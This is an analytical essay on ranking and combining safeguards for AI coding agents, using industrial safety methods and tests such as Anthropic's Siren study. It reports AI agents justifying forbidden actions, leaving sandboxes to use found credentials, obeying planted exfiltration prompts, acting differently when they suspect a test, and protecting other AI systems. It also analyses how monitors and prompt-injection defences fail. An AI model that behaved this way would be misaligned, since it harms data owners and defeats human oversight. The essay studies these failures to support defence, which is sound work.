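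Anyone who can download a model's weights can also remove its training on purpose. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay by Sophie Kim, explains that skilled users can often remove a model's refusals with moderate effort, or download a copy from which someone else has already removed them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that auditors who only test a model's inputs and outputs can't assess the risks from such modifications.

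An administrator can undo an access limit even faster, with one line of text, but the change is visible in the settings, which the company can check before each session. To find out whether a model's refusals have weakened, the company has to rerun its tests.

### Pressure

A model doesn't get tired or run late as a technician does, but it is more likely to issue unsafe commands in some situations, such as when it can't finish a task within the rules or encounters a planted instruction. Lu and Bengio report that in several 2026 incidents, agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that an action was out of bounds and then justified it. One agent reasoned that the task was otherwise impossible and that other agents were already doing the same thing.

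Newer models may behave more safely. In one of the incidents, an older Claude model continued after concluding that its target was probably a real organisation, while in another, a newer model reached the same conclusion and stopped. Two cases can't establish a trend, but we would expect this difference if training had improved. The cases also show why the distinction between worker and machine is hard to apply. The developer had changed the product, as a machine-builder would, but the outcome still depended on a decision the model made during the job.

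None of these pressures on the agent affects a read-only account. A capable agent may still look for a flaw in the database server, while technicians rarely look for flaws in guardrails. Extrinsic controls for AI therefore face a kind of pressure that most industrial ones do not.

Model training resembles a machine modification in how developers make it and in that it lasts as long as nobody changes the weights. It is closer to worker training in how far anyone can verify it and rely on it under pressure. Since the hierarchy ranks measures mainly by reliability, the lower position fits model training better for now. Better verification methods would be the strongest reason to move it up.

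### A ranking made for AI

McDermid, Clegg, Jia and Habli, safety engineers at the University of York, rank controls for AI directly, so there is no need to decide whether a model is a worker or a machine. Of their five levels, the first is extrinsic controls that engineers can assure by conventional methods, and the fourth is controls inside the model.

Assurance here means justified confidence, as in a University of York article on human control of AI. Engineers can get it for a small conventional program by writing down exactly what the program must do, reviewing the code and testing every branch. They can't do this for a large neural network, because nobody wrote down its behaviour. The York article also calls for assurance that human controls are effective and reliable, so adding a supervisor isn't enough without evidence that the supervisor will notice and act.

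The ranking comes with two examples, a drone and an AI system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The drone suits extrinsic control well because a separate program could compare the drone's position with a fixed boundary and order a landing if it strays outside, whatever route the AI has planned. Engineers could test that program thoroughly.

Sepsis is a harder case. Doctors often treat it with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and a sudden change of dose can harm the patient. A simple external program could cap the change between doses, but it couldn't determine which dose within the cap suits a particular patient. In 2021, Jia and colleagues addressed the same hazard by designing and training the model itself to avoid sudden changes. The two methods would work well together, because the cap would prevent the worst errors and the training would improve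 the choices within it.

The York paper expresses uncertainty about the order of levels three and four. Swapping them would move training from fourth to third, still below conventionally assured external controls. Settling the order would require failure rates for both kinds of control on the same system, which are hard to get when failures are rare.

Lu and Bengio also warn against using a model to guard a copy of itself. The guard counts as extrinsic because it is outside the agent, but it has the same weights and probably the same blind spots. If a planted instruction leads the agent to treat a customer table as disposable, it may mislead the guard too. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats two safeguards at once. Lu and Bengio also mention what researchers call peer preservation, in which models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems. *AI Alignment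 Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether alignment techniques in general fail independently or together, which affects how much protection a second safeguard adds.

A control's rank doesn't show how much it reduces an AI system's usefulness. In an appendix to *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) rated arguments based on isolating the system as strong in practicality and in the maximum protection isolation can give, but weak in scalability. As companies ask agents to do more, they have to open more of the channels that isolation would close.

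### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, go further than ranking training low. They argue that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe makes no sense without saying where and how someone will use it. Their main concern is misuse, and their best example is phishing. A phishing email contains a request to click a link before a deadline, as plenty of legitimate emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never has to show the model, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones too.

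"AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" argues that requests made for harmful purposes often look harmless. Most questions that a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about general biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. The paper cites research in which true but misleading posts did about 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. It concludes that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences include email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

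The argument is strong where the attacker controls what the model sees, but the paper acknowledges that it is weaker for accidents. The coding agent, for example, can go beyond one paragraph of context by querying the database, reading the company's notes on test accounts and asking the engineer what "old" means. Training it to collect this information before acting could prevent many wrong deletions. Some facts may still be out of its reach, such as whether last night's backup worked.

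Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its context of use. He wrote that finding the best place takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either one don't help. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models is not useless and list exceptions to their own claim. O'Keefe's position is easier to defend as a general statement, but it helps a company less in deciding where to start.

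The exceptions Narayanan and Kapoor name, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text, show the limits of extrinsic controls. The output is itself the harm, so there is no later step, like the click on a phishing link, at which another defence could intervene. (They first listed non-consensual intimate images too, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person pictured consented.) A company that runs the model on its own servers can still put a filter between the model and the user. The filter is extrinsic, but it has to recognise the forbidden content, which usually takes another trained model.

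When someone runs a downloaded model at home, even the filter is optional. Kim points out that there is no built-in logging or monitoring. Training may therefore be the only safeguard that reaches the user, and the user can remove it. The developer's remaining option is to withhold the weights, which is a form of elimination.

Deployment controls also leave a less dramatic gap in ordinary office work. Once the coding agent has permission to delete customer accounts, the database can limit it to one table or to ten rows an hour, but those limits don't prevent it from mistaking a real customer called Testa for a test account. Unless a person checks each row, avoiding that mistake depends on the model's training.

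### Analysing the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped found a discipline called system safety. Its practitioners see safety as a result of how people, software, equipment and rules interact, not as a property of any single component. They start by looking for hazards rather than ranking measures. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss under bad conditions. For each hazard, they ask what should keep the system out of that state and why that safeguard might fail.

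*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe's later policy brief, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), illustrates both parts of this lesson. Aviation uses imperfect AI weather forecasts safely because real-time measurements correct them and pilots know how to respond to sudden changes. A facial recognition system may work perfectly and still do great harm when its owner uses it to persecute a minority. Dobbe concludes that training with human feedback may make a model more reliable but can't by itself support a claim that the model is safe.

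Leveson's method treats whatever makes the decisions as a controller and asks four things about it. For the coding agent:

- Does it have the right goal and limits? "Delete old test accounts" leaves out "and never a real customer".
- Can it act on the system, and can it undo what it does?
- Can it observe the state of the system, such as which accounts placed an order last week?
- Does its picture of the system match reality?

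Accidents often follow from a mismatch on the last point. Suppose the company keeps a practice copy of its database, and somebody renames the two so that the agent connects to the live one. The agent deletes 4,000 accounts exactly as instructed, with a valid credential, on a working server, so no component has failed. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that AI systems in general can also create a hazard while operating exactly as their developers trained them. Clear names for the two databases would have prevented this accident, but few people would look for such a measure under either training or access limits.

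System safety also changes how one thinks about the person supervising the agent. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. US accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for assessing risk poorly, overseeing its drivers weakly and failing to address the complacency that automation produces. An engineer who has approved 200 harmless commands and then approves a bad one is in a similar position to the driver. Leveson advises changing the conditions of the job. The agent could delete accounts in small batches, and the database could keep them recoverable for a month, giving the engineer time to notice and reverse a mistake.

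Industry's hierarchy can work together with whole-system analysis, which finds the hazards, while the hierarchy suggests which kind of remedy to try first. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also takes a whole-system approach, although Habli co-wrote the York ranking. *Out of Control* (2025) arranges controls in layers, from hardware up to society, and stresses that each layer has limits. For example, no hardware control can repair faulty software logic. These layers help show what a control can affect, but they leave open which one a company should prefer.

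System safety takes a lot of work and seldom produces a simple answer. Barrett and colleagues studied only a simple arrangement with one controller, left out systems with several AI agents, and did not try to address alignment. They leave open whether the method would work for AI far more capable than today's. Dobbe also warns that the flexibility of AI makes these methods hard to apply. He calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron, but his examples don't support a claim that strong. They show that nobody can establish a model's safety in isolation, but a well-designed system might still be able to use a general-purpose model safely.

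### The coding agent's safeguards, classified

The table lists the coding agent's safeguards at the nearest level of the industrial hierarchy. Some of the matches are loose because the hierarchy was designed to protect people, and most of these safeguards protect data.

| Safeguard | What has to go right | Place | Nearest industrial level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented records instead of the live database | Nobody connects the live one | Extrinsic | Elimination |
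| Safety training | The tendency holds in each new situation | Intrinsic | Administrative; substitution if the model counts as a machine |
| Read-only credentials | The server enforces its permissions | Extrinsic | Engineering |
| Sandbox with the network off | The software has no gap and the settings are right | Extrinsic | Engineering |
| Fixed rule that blocks large deletions | The rule covers the command | Extrinsic | Engineering |
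| Monitoring by a second model that blocks automatically | The second model recognises the bad command | Extrinsic | Engineering, but hard to assure |
| Monitoring that holds a command for approval | A person reads it and refuses | Extrinsic | Administrative |
| Monitoring that sends an alert afterwards | A person responds in time | Extrinsic | Administrative |
| System prompt | The model follows it | Outside the weights, but works through them | Administrative |
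| Backups | Someone made them and can restore them | Extrinsic | Protective equipment |

Monitoring appears at two levels because the word covers different arrangements. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a checker that vetoes any action that breaks a fixed rule, such as sending data to an address that isn't on an approved list. The veto works without human action, so it is an engineering control. The book also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions such as deleting files, and puts both measures in one category, "architecture-level controls". The industrial ranking separates them because the quality of the approval depends on the attention of the person who gives it.

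Human reviewers also see only part of what agents do. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which analyses how AI developers use agents internally, assumes that automated filters do most of the checking and that human auditors examine a minority of cases in depth. In such a system, automated filtering and human review belong on different levels of the ranking, even if the company buys them as one product.

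The York ranking separates two kinds of automatic monitor that the industrial ranking treats alike. Engineers can assure a fixed rule by conventional methods, which would put it on York's first level. They can't use those methods to assure a second model that judges commands, like the one in Codex's Auto-review, so it doesn't qualify for that level, even though it also blocks commands without waiting for a person. If the second model is a copy of the agent, the warning about self-guarding also applies.

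Requiring approval before an action and sending an alert after it are both administrative controls, but they fail differently. If the engineer is at lunch, a command to delete rows from the customer table waits for approval, whereas an alert goes unread while the deletions continue. An approval step can therefore work like a barrier when nobody responds, but it is weakest when someone clicks "allow" without reading the request.

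A company can also lose the engineering controls in the table without deciding to. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that coding agents on a user's own computer commonly inherit that user's credentials, which tend to be permissive. If the user is a database administrator, the agent inherits the administrator's permission to delete data. Unless someone sets up a sandbox or a narrower account, the remaining controls are mostly training, the system prompt and any person watching the screen.

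## When one safeguard can replace another: the arithmetic

Ranking training below a sandbox doesn't show how much training it would take to make up for a missing sandbox. A rough answer needs only multiplication. Over a year of an agent's work:

harmful actions = tasks × a × m × b

Here a is the chance that the model attempts something harmful during a task, m is the chance that monitoring misses the attempt, and b is the chance that the boundary (the sandbox and access limits together) fails to contain it. Training lowers a, better monitoring lowers m, and better containment lowers b.

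### The coding agent in numbers

Suppose the coding agent does 10,000 tasks a year and attempts something harmful in 1% of them, or 100 times. Its monitor misses 17% of attempts, the rate Anthropic gives for the automatic checker in its coding agent, Claude Code. That leaves 17 unblocked attempts a year if the failures are independent, so that whatever leads the model to attempt harm doesn't also make the monitor more likely to miss it.

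The 1% is an assumption, but a plausible one. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response, and a long task may contain 200. At a rate of 0.01% per completion, about 2% of such tasks would include at least one attempt. However, getting around a restriction isn't always harmful, and the reported rate excludes any attempts that monitoring missed.

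The damage depends on whether the boundary holds. An unblocked attempt that stays inside the sandbox might cost the company $500 in lost work, while one that gets the customer table out might cost $200,000. The expected damage is then:

damage = tasks × a × m × [(1 − b) × $500 + b × $200,000]

If the boundary fails 1% of the time, each unblocked attempt costs $2,495 on average.

| Arrangement | Attempts | Unblocked | Outside the boundary | Expected damage |
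|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 17 | 0.17 | $42,000 |
| Training ten times better | 10 | 1.7 | 0.017 | $4,200 |
| Monitor ten times better | 100 | 1.7 | 0.017 | $4,200 |
| No monitor | 100 | 100 | 1 | $250,000 |
| No boundary | 100 | 17 | 17 | $3.4 million |

Tenfold better training and a tenfold better monitor give the same result, so on paper one can replace the other. The company could remove the monitor without increasing the damage if training cut attempts about sixfold. Removing the boundary would require training to cut attempts eightyfold, from one task in 100 to one in about 8,000. Leaks, the worst case, would then be only slightly more likely, with 0.21 expected a year instead of 0.17.

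Some boundaries are so effective that no realistic improvement in training would match them. For example, if a read-only account rejects every deletion, b is practically zero for deletions.

### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying a by m is correct only if m is the miss rate for the attempts this model makes. A published miss rate is an average over a particular mix of attempts. If 78 of the agent's 100 attempts were blatant and 22 were subtle, and the monitor missed 5% of the blatant ones and 60% of the subtle ones, it would miss about 17 in total. If all 100 were subtle, it would miss 60.

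Better training can change the mix of blatant and subtle attempts. Blatant ones are probably the easiest to train away, because developers can recognise and penalise them. If training cuts the total from 100 to 10 and all ten that remain are subtle, the monitor will miss six of them, rather than the 1.7 it would miss if the mix had stayed the same. Total attempts fall tenfold, but missed attempts fall less than threefold, because training removed mostly attempts the monitor was already catching.

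Anthropic's results for prompt injection may show this effect. Shade, an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes, small detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The probes cut successful attacks on Opus 5 from 0.56% of attempts to 0.18%, but on Claude Mythos 5 only from 0.45% to 0.41%. Perhaps most of the attacks that still work on Mythos 5 also get past the probes. But each Mythos 5 figure comes from only about 35 successes, in a handful of scenarios, so chance could explain much of the difference.

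Adding a second monitor has the same limitation. Two monitors that each miss 17% would together miss 2.9% if they failed independently. If a fifth of each one's misses came from a shared cause, such as a disguise that fools any model of their type, they would together miss about 5%. The shared cause accounts for 3.4 percentage points of that, which would remain even if the developer fixed every other fault in both monitors.

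Anthropic says two layers of its auto mode "fail independently", because the probes check data coming in and a classifier checks actions going out. Checking at different points makes independence more plausible but doesn't prove it, since an instruction that resembles ordinary work might get past both. None of the browser test's attacks on Opus 5 succeeded with auto mode on, which is a strong result for the combination. But Anthropic reports results only for the two layers together, so the test can't show whether their failures were independent.

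A boundary outside the model and a trained habit inside it can also fail for the same reason. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, after a configuration error like the one Lu and Bengio describe. The error opened the boundary and also made the models' instructions false, because they described a simulation without internet access. A model trained to leave real systems alone has less reason to hold back if it believes its targets are simulated.

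### When the inputs change

Even if the failures are independent, a, b and the damage can change after the company has measured them.

An attacker can raise the attempt rate. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but contained a request to send out secret credentials. Anthropic reports that the model complied in 24 of 25 runs. Monitoring helped little, because Anthropic's model-level defences rely on what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. If 100 of the coding agent's 10,000 tasks began with a prompt like that, they could produce 96 unblocked attempts. Only the boundary could then stop them, which is also what Anthropic concluded from the exercise.

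The damage an agent can do grows with its access. If attempts fall tenfold but the company then trusts the agent with data worth ten times as much, the company's expected loss stays the same. Anthropic describes this pattern in its own products, where safeguards and training have steadily made failures less likely while the potential damage has kept growing. In April 2026 it decided not to release one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the potential damage too high.

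More capable models may also get through boundaries more often. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. That isn't an estimate of b for an ordinary sandbox, since the experiment deliberately included both the weakness and the temptation. But they also say that more capable models are better at finding ways out and can do more serious things once outside. However, recent models went on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones.

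A company that upgrades its model may therefore change several terms at once. If the new model attempts harm a third as often but each attempt is three times as likely to get through the boundary, the expected number of leaks stays at 0.17 a year. The company would see fewer alerts and might think it was safer.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

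1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Anthropic reports that on Agent Red Teaming, a Gray Swan benchmark, prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single try and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive tries. If the tries were independent, the success rate after 100 would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

Rounding could explain the whole gap. A true single-try rate of 0.05% would give 4.9% after 100 tries, and a rate of 0.15% would give 13.9%, so the two published figures are consistent with the tries being independent.

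Clustering could also explain it. The 0.1% is an average across scenarios, and some are easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed on 2% of tries in one scenario out of twenty and never succeed in the other nineteen. The average is still 0.1%, but after 100 tries at each scenario an attacker would have succeeded in only 4.3% of them on average, because extra tries don't help in the other nineteen. Variation of this kind always brings the result below the independent figure.

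Adaptation has the opposite effect, because an attacker who learns from each failure does better on later tries. It may have mattered less here than you would expect from the word "adaptive", because the benchmark's attacks weren't necessarily tailored to Opus 4.7's responses. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan chose them from a pool that expert attackers had refined against frontier models, and favoured those that worked on several models.

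Other models' results suggest that clustering is common. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol figures are from the Opus 5 system card. The tests differ, so only the last two columns within the same row should be compared with each other.

| Model | One try | Number of tries | Observed success | If tries were independent |
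|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The clearest case of clustering is a test in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15. If the attempts had been independent and the scenarios equally vulnerable, Shade would have succeeded in about nine scenarios, but all its successes were in one. The success rate is about 7.5% in that scenario and may be close to zero in the other 13. A company therefore can't judge its own risk from the average and has to find out whether its agent does anything like the vulnerable task.

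The blogger Alderson estimates from the Opus 5 results that an attacker would need about 500 tries on average. This matches the single-try success rate of 0.2%, though the 15-try figure implies closer to 740. Both estimates hold only if tries are independent. If successes cluster, an attacker might succeed within a dozen tries in one workflow and never in another. Alderson's broader argument, that a fix for a known vulnerability has to work every time, doesn't depend on the exact number. He says nobody would call a database flaw fixed if the fix worked 99.99% of the time.

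He is right about attackers who can easily retry, but the standard is too strict for accidents. Nobody is searching for the one case in 10,000 that fails, and reducing accidents tenfold prevents nine out of ten. Anthropic also points out that its tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenarios, whereas real attackers usually can't see their target and risk detection with every try. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, security expert Schneier (2026) writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

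Monitoring can detect failed attacks and so limit how many tries an attacker gets, which training can't do. If the company locks out an attacker after ten failed tries, an attack with a 0.1% chance of success per try works about 1% of the time. But some attackers don't need to retry. If 10,000 agents read a malicious web page that has the same 0.1% chance against each, the attack will succeed against about ten of them.

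### How much testing a low rate takes

Removing the boundary was acceptable on paper if training cut the attempt rate to one task in 8,000. The company would have to show this with about 24,000 clean runs, because n clean runs put an upper bound of roughly 3/n on the rate. Doing that many runs is feasible.

Showing that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. At a minute each, that is nearly six years of computing, although a developer could run many trials at once. A single failure would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million.

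Clustered trials are weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials. In the browser test, attackers had ten tries in each of 129 scenarios, and with auto mode on, all 1,290 failed against Opus 5. If the tries were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.23%. If success depends mainly on the scenario, the bound should be based on the number of scenarios, which makes it 3/129, or 2.3%. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic also cautions that the failure rates from its audits aren't estimates of how often failures happen in use, because the audits deliberately look for interesting failures.

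Using two safeguards can greatly reduce the amount of testing if they fail independently. About 3,000 clean trials of each can show that neither fails more than once in a thousand times. If the failures are independent, multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million, with far fewer than the three million trials needed to show that rate directly. But testing the safeguards separately provides no evidence of independence. To check it by testing alone, the company would have to run them together and wait for joint failures, which would take millions of trials.

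### Layer of protection analysis

Process industries such as chemicals and oil refining have the same problem, because a plant can't observe enough explosions to measure how often its safeguards fail together. Companies in these industries developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published the founding book on it in 2001. LOPA multiplies probabilities much as the formula for the agent does, but it has strict rules about which safeguards can be counted.

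An analyst takes one accident scenario at a time and estimates how often its initiating event happens, meaning the failure that starts it. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, gives the formula:

accident frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

A layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it doesn't work when needed. If the resulting frequency is higher than the company tolerates, the company adds another layer. The estimates are conservative and deliberately rough, usually to the nearest power of ten. Wen lists typical PFDs of 0.1 for an operator responding to an alarm and 0.01 for an automatic control loop.

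Suppose a storage tank's filling control fails once every ten years. An operator should then hear an alarm and stop the flow, and if the operator doesn't, a separate automatic shut-off should close the valve. The operator fails one time in ten and the shut-off one time in 100, so multiplying gives one overflow in 10,000 years. But if the shut-off uses the same level sensor as the filling control, and a fault in that sensor started the accident, the reading will indicate that the tank isn't full and the shut-off will leave the valve open. The analyst then has to drop the shut-off from the calculation, and the estimate becomes one overflow in 100 years. If the alarm uses that sensor too, the estimate becomes one overflow in ten years.

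AIChE's *LOPA* counts a safeguard as a layer only if it prevents the accident when it works as designed, is independent of the initiating event and of the components of other layers, and can be audited to check that it still works. AIChE's longer list of attributes also includes access security and management of change. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, warns that analysts often misjudge which safeguards qualify, and that the same safeguard may count in one scenario but not in another. Kenexis, another consultancy, describes an extra precaution, which is to credit a plant's ordinary control system with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten.

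For the coding agent, the initiating event is the model issuing a harmful command. Training can't count as a layer against that event, because the event is a failure of training. Training instead lowers the initiating frequency, and a tenfold reduction there lowers the final figure as much as adding a layer with a PFD of 0.1. But the analyst can't count training once for making harmful commands rare and again for stopping them. The system prompt gets no separate credit either, since it works only through the same model.

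A read-only account would easily qualify as an independent safeguard, as long as the agent can't change its own permissions. A sandbox qualifies on similar terms. It would be harder to count the sandbox as independent if the harness that runs the agent's commands also decides which ones must run inside it, since one bug could then both cause an accident and disable the protection. Industrial plants have a similar problem. *Demonstrating Separation and Independence of Automated Systems* (2015) points out that automation can both cause an abnormal event and be responsible for responding to it.

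Whether the monitor counts as a layer depends on the scenario. If the agent mistakes a real customer for a test account, a different model that checks the command against the order history could count. A copy of the agent shouldn't count, because it would probably make the same mistake. In the phishing scenario, even a different model might not count, because the instruction looks legitimate to any monitor that goes by the user's wishes.

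*Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* calls it pessimistic to ignore the protection that partly dependent safeguards provide, although treating them as independent may be too optimistic. For the coding agent, a reasonable compromise is to use the monitor's miss rate on the hardest attempts. At a miss rate of 60%, the company would rely on the monitor to stop 40 of 100 attempts rather than 83.

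LOPA is harder to apply to AI agents because there is less data behind the estimates. Industry has collected failure data on safety equipment for decades (one offshore handbook dates from 1981), while a company's figures for an agent may come from a few months of testing on a single model. Agents may also get better at defeating other safeguards, which a level sensor does not. Under management of change, a company that replaced its model would have to estimate the attempt rate, the miss rate and the strength of the boundary again. If 24,000 clean runs had justified removing a sandbox, it would have to repeat them for each new version.

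## Experiments on how far training changes what models do

In the coding agent example, better training could make up for removing the monitor if it cut harmful attempts about sixfold, and for removing the boundary if it cut them eightyfold. Researchers have reported reductions of around thirtyfold in some experiments since 2025, but they measured these in artificial tests, and a model may behave differently in ordinary work.

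### Anthropic's Siren study

Anthropic's Siren, which came out on 24 November 2026, is the closest of these experiments to the coding agent's situation. O'Rahilly and Kaviani set up 26 sandboxes using five kinds of isolation, from light separation to complete virtual machines. Each had an easy-to-find configuration error or publicly known vulnerability, because they wanted to measure whether a model would use an opening, not how well it could find one. All the sandboxes ran inside a stronger one with no connection to the outside world.

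In each scenario the model received a routine system administration task, some of which it could not finish from inside the sandbox. Each scenario also had a honeypot outside the sandbox, which was bait that would help with the task, such as a file, a credential or an imitation internet service. Additional text increased the temptation with a request for a thorough search, an emphasis on the stakes or a sense of urgency. None of this text gave the model permission to leave the sandbox, and AI judges discarded any that seemed to. Six Claude models went through more than 1,700 scenarios without the safeguards that Anthropic's products normally have.

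In a comparable scenario, the coding agent would be asked to delete test accounts. Its sandbox would contain no database password, but a set-up mistake would have left an administrator's password readable in a folder outside the sandbox.

Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes three measures. A model "reached outside" if it looked at, or tried to access, anything beyond the sandbox. It "used" the honeypot if it then did something with it. Anthropic counted this use as misaligned only if no reasonable reading of the scenario allowed it. In the password example, opening the outside folder would count as reaching outside, and logging in with the password as use. Whether the login was also misaligned would depend on what the engineer had asked for.

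The four recent models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios, but their rates of misaligned use were 0.6–1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. In a typical case, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the agent read a credential it had found outside and ran a command with it, after concluding that its task allowed this.

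Several press reports confused the measures. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren* gave 0.6–1.6% as the rate at which the 5.5 models left the sandbox, and the Russian article *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) gave it as the rate of escape attempts. The rate of reaching outside the sandbox was at least 13 times as high. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) warned readers about this distinction. It matters to a company thinking of removing a sandbox, because an agent can see confidential salaries just by looking through a payroll folder.

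### What Anthropic could not explain

Misaligned use fell by a factor of 16 to 43 from Mythos 5 to the recent models. If training alone caused that drop, and the drop carried over to real work, training would be enough to replace the coding agent's monitor but not its boundary.

Anthropic can't say how much of the fall came from safety training. It attributes part of the fall to examples of respecting boundaries, which it had added to its supervised training data and to some of its reinforcement learning. But it says these examples aren't enough to explain the result for Mythos 5.2, whose use of outside resources declined during reinforcement learning. The six models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one kind of training. Training two copies of a model identically except for the boundary examples could isolate the effect of those examples.

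The results also depend on how Anthropic wrote the scenarios. Anthropic re-ran them without parts of the tempting text, and HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説* reports that phrases about permissions or searching more widely may have prompted models to reach outside the sandbox. An engineer who tells the coding agent to "look everywhere" could therefore unintentionally make this behavior more likely.

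Anthropic cautions that none of these rates estimates how often its models misbehave in real use. Every Siren scenario contains an easy way out and something useful beyond it, while most real tasks contain neither. If ten of the coding agent's 10,000 yearly tasks offered that combination, a misuse rate of 1.6% would produce one case about every six years, and a rate of 25.8% would produce two or three a year. But nobody knows whether the number of such tasks is ten or 1,000, and the model may also behave differently when the situation is real.

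### Written rules, reporting tools and command checks

Anthropic then tested three measures that a company can add without retraining the model. The first was a description of the sandbox in the system prompt, along with six rules. Among other things, the rules banned reading the host computer's files outside the workspace, using credentials unrelated to the task, and sending data to unapproved destinations. They also required the model to stop and report if it lacked something it needed. With the rules in place, models reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often.

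The rules worked much better on the recent models, which then reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, compared with nearly a quarter for the older model, Mythos 5. The rules had cut Mythos 5's rate by at least 68%, so it must have reached outside in roughly three quarters of scenarios or more without them. This suggests that the newer models improved less at staying inside than at leaving the honeypot alone. They reached outside between a fifth and a half as often as Mythos 5 when neither had the rules, while their rate of misuse was at most a sixteenth of Mythos 5's.

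The second measure, a tool for reporting a flaw to the people in charge of the sandbox, lowered the rate at which models reached outside it by 7 to 33 percentage points. When Anthropic also let models see whether another model had already reported the flaw, the recent models reached outside in 1.1–10% of scenarios. A reporting tool helps because it gives an agent that can't finish its task something else to do. It can also lead someone to fix the sandbox, which training the agent to ignore the flaw would not do.

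For the third measure, Anthropic used the command classifier from Claude Code's auto mode. When Anthropic replayed the episodes of misuse, the classifier blocked the first command aimed at the honeypot in 96–100% of them. That is better than the 83% implied by Anthropic's published miss rate, but Anthropic had tuned the classifier on these same episodes. The test also covered only shell commands, and some of Claude Code's tools, including its file readers, bypass the classifier.

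| Result | Added measures | Four recent models | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached outside | None | 21–32% | Roughly 75% or more (inferred) |
| Reached outside | Written rules | About 2% or less | Nearly 25% |
| Misaligned use | None | 0.6–1.6% | 25.8% |
| Misaligned use | All three | 0% | 0.1% |

The combination lowered two models' completion rates by about nine percentage points on tasks that they could have finished without leaving the sandbox. A result of 0% also gives less assurance than it appears to, because the 1,700 scenarios share only 26 sandboxes. If the scenarios were independent, finding no misuse would put the true rate for such scenarios below about 0.2% by the 3/n rule. Anthropic says companies still have to configure and patch their sandboxes properly, because the three measures only make an escape less likely.

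### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness could make Siren's results misleading. If a model avoids the honeypot because the scenario looks like a test, the developer will measure a low rate of misuse that may not hold when the model finds a real password.

Sonnet 5.5 wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test in 67% of Siren scenarios. The four recent models did this in 43–67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The recent models also behaved better, and Anthropic doesn't know whether suspecting a test made them careful or whether training produced both the suspicion and the better behavior.

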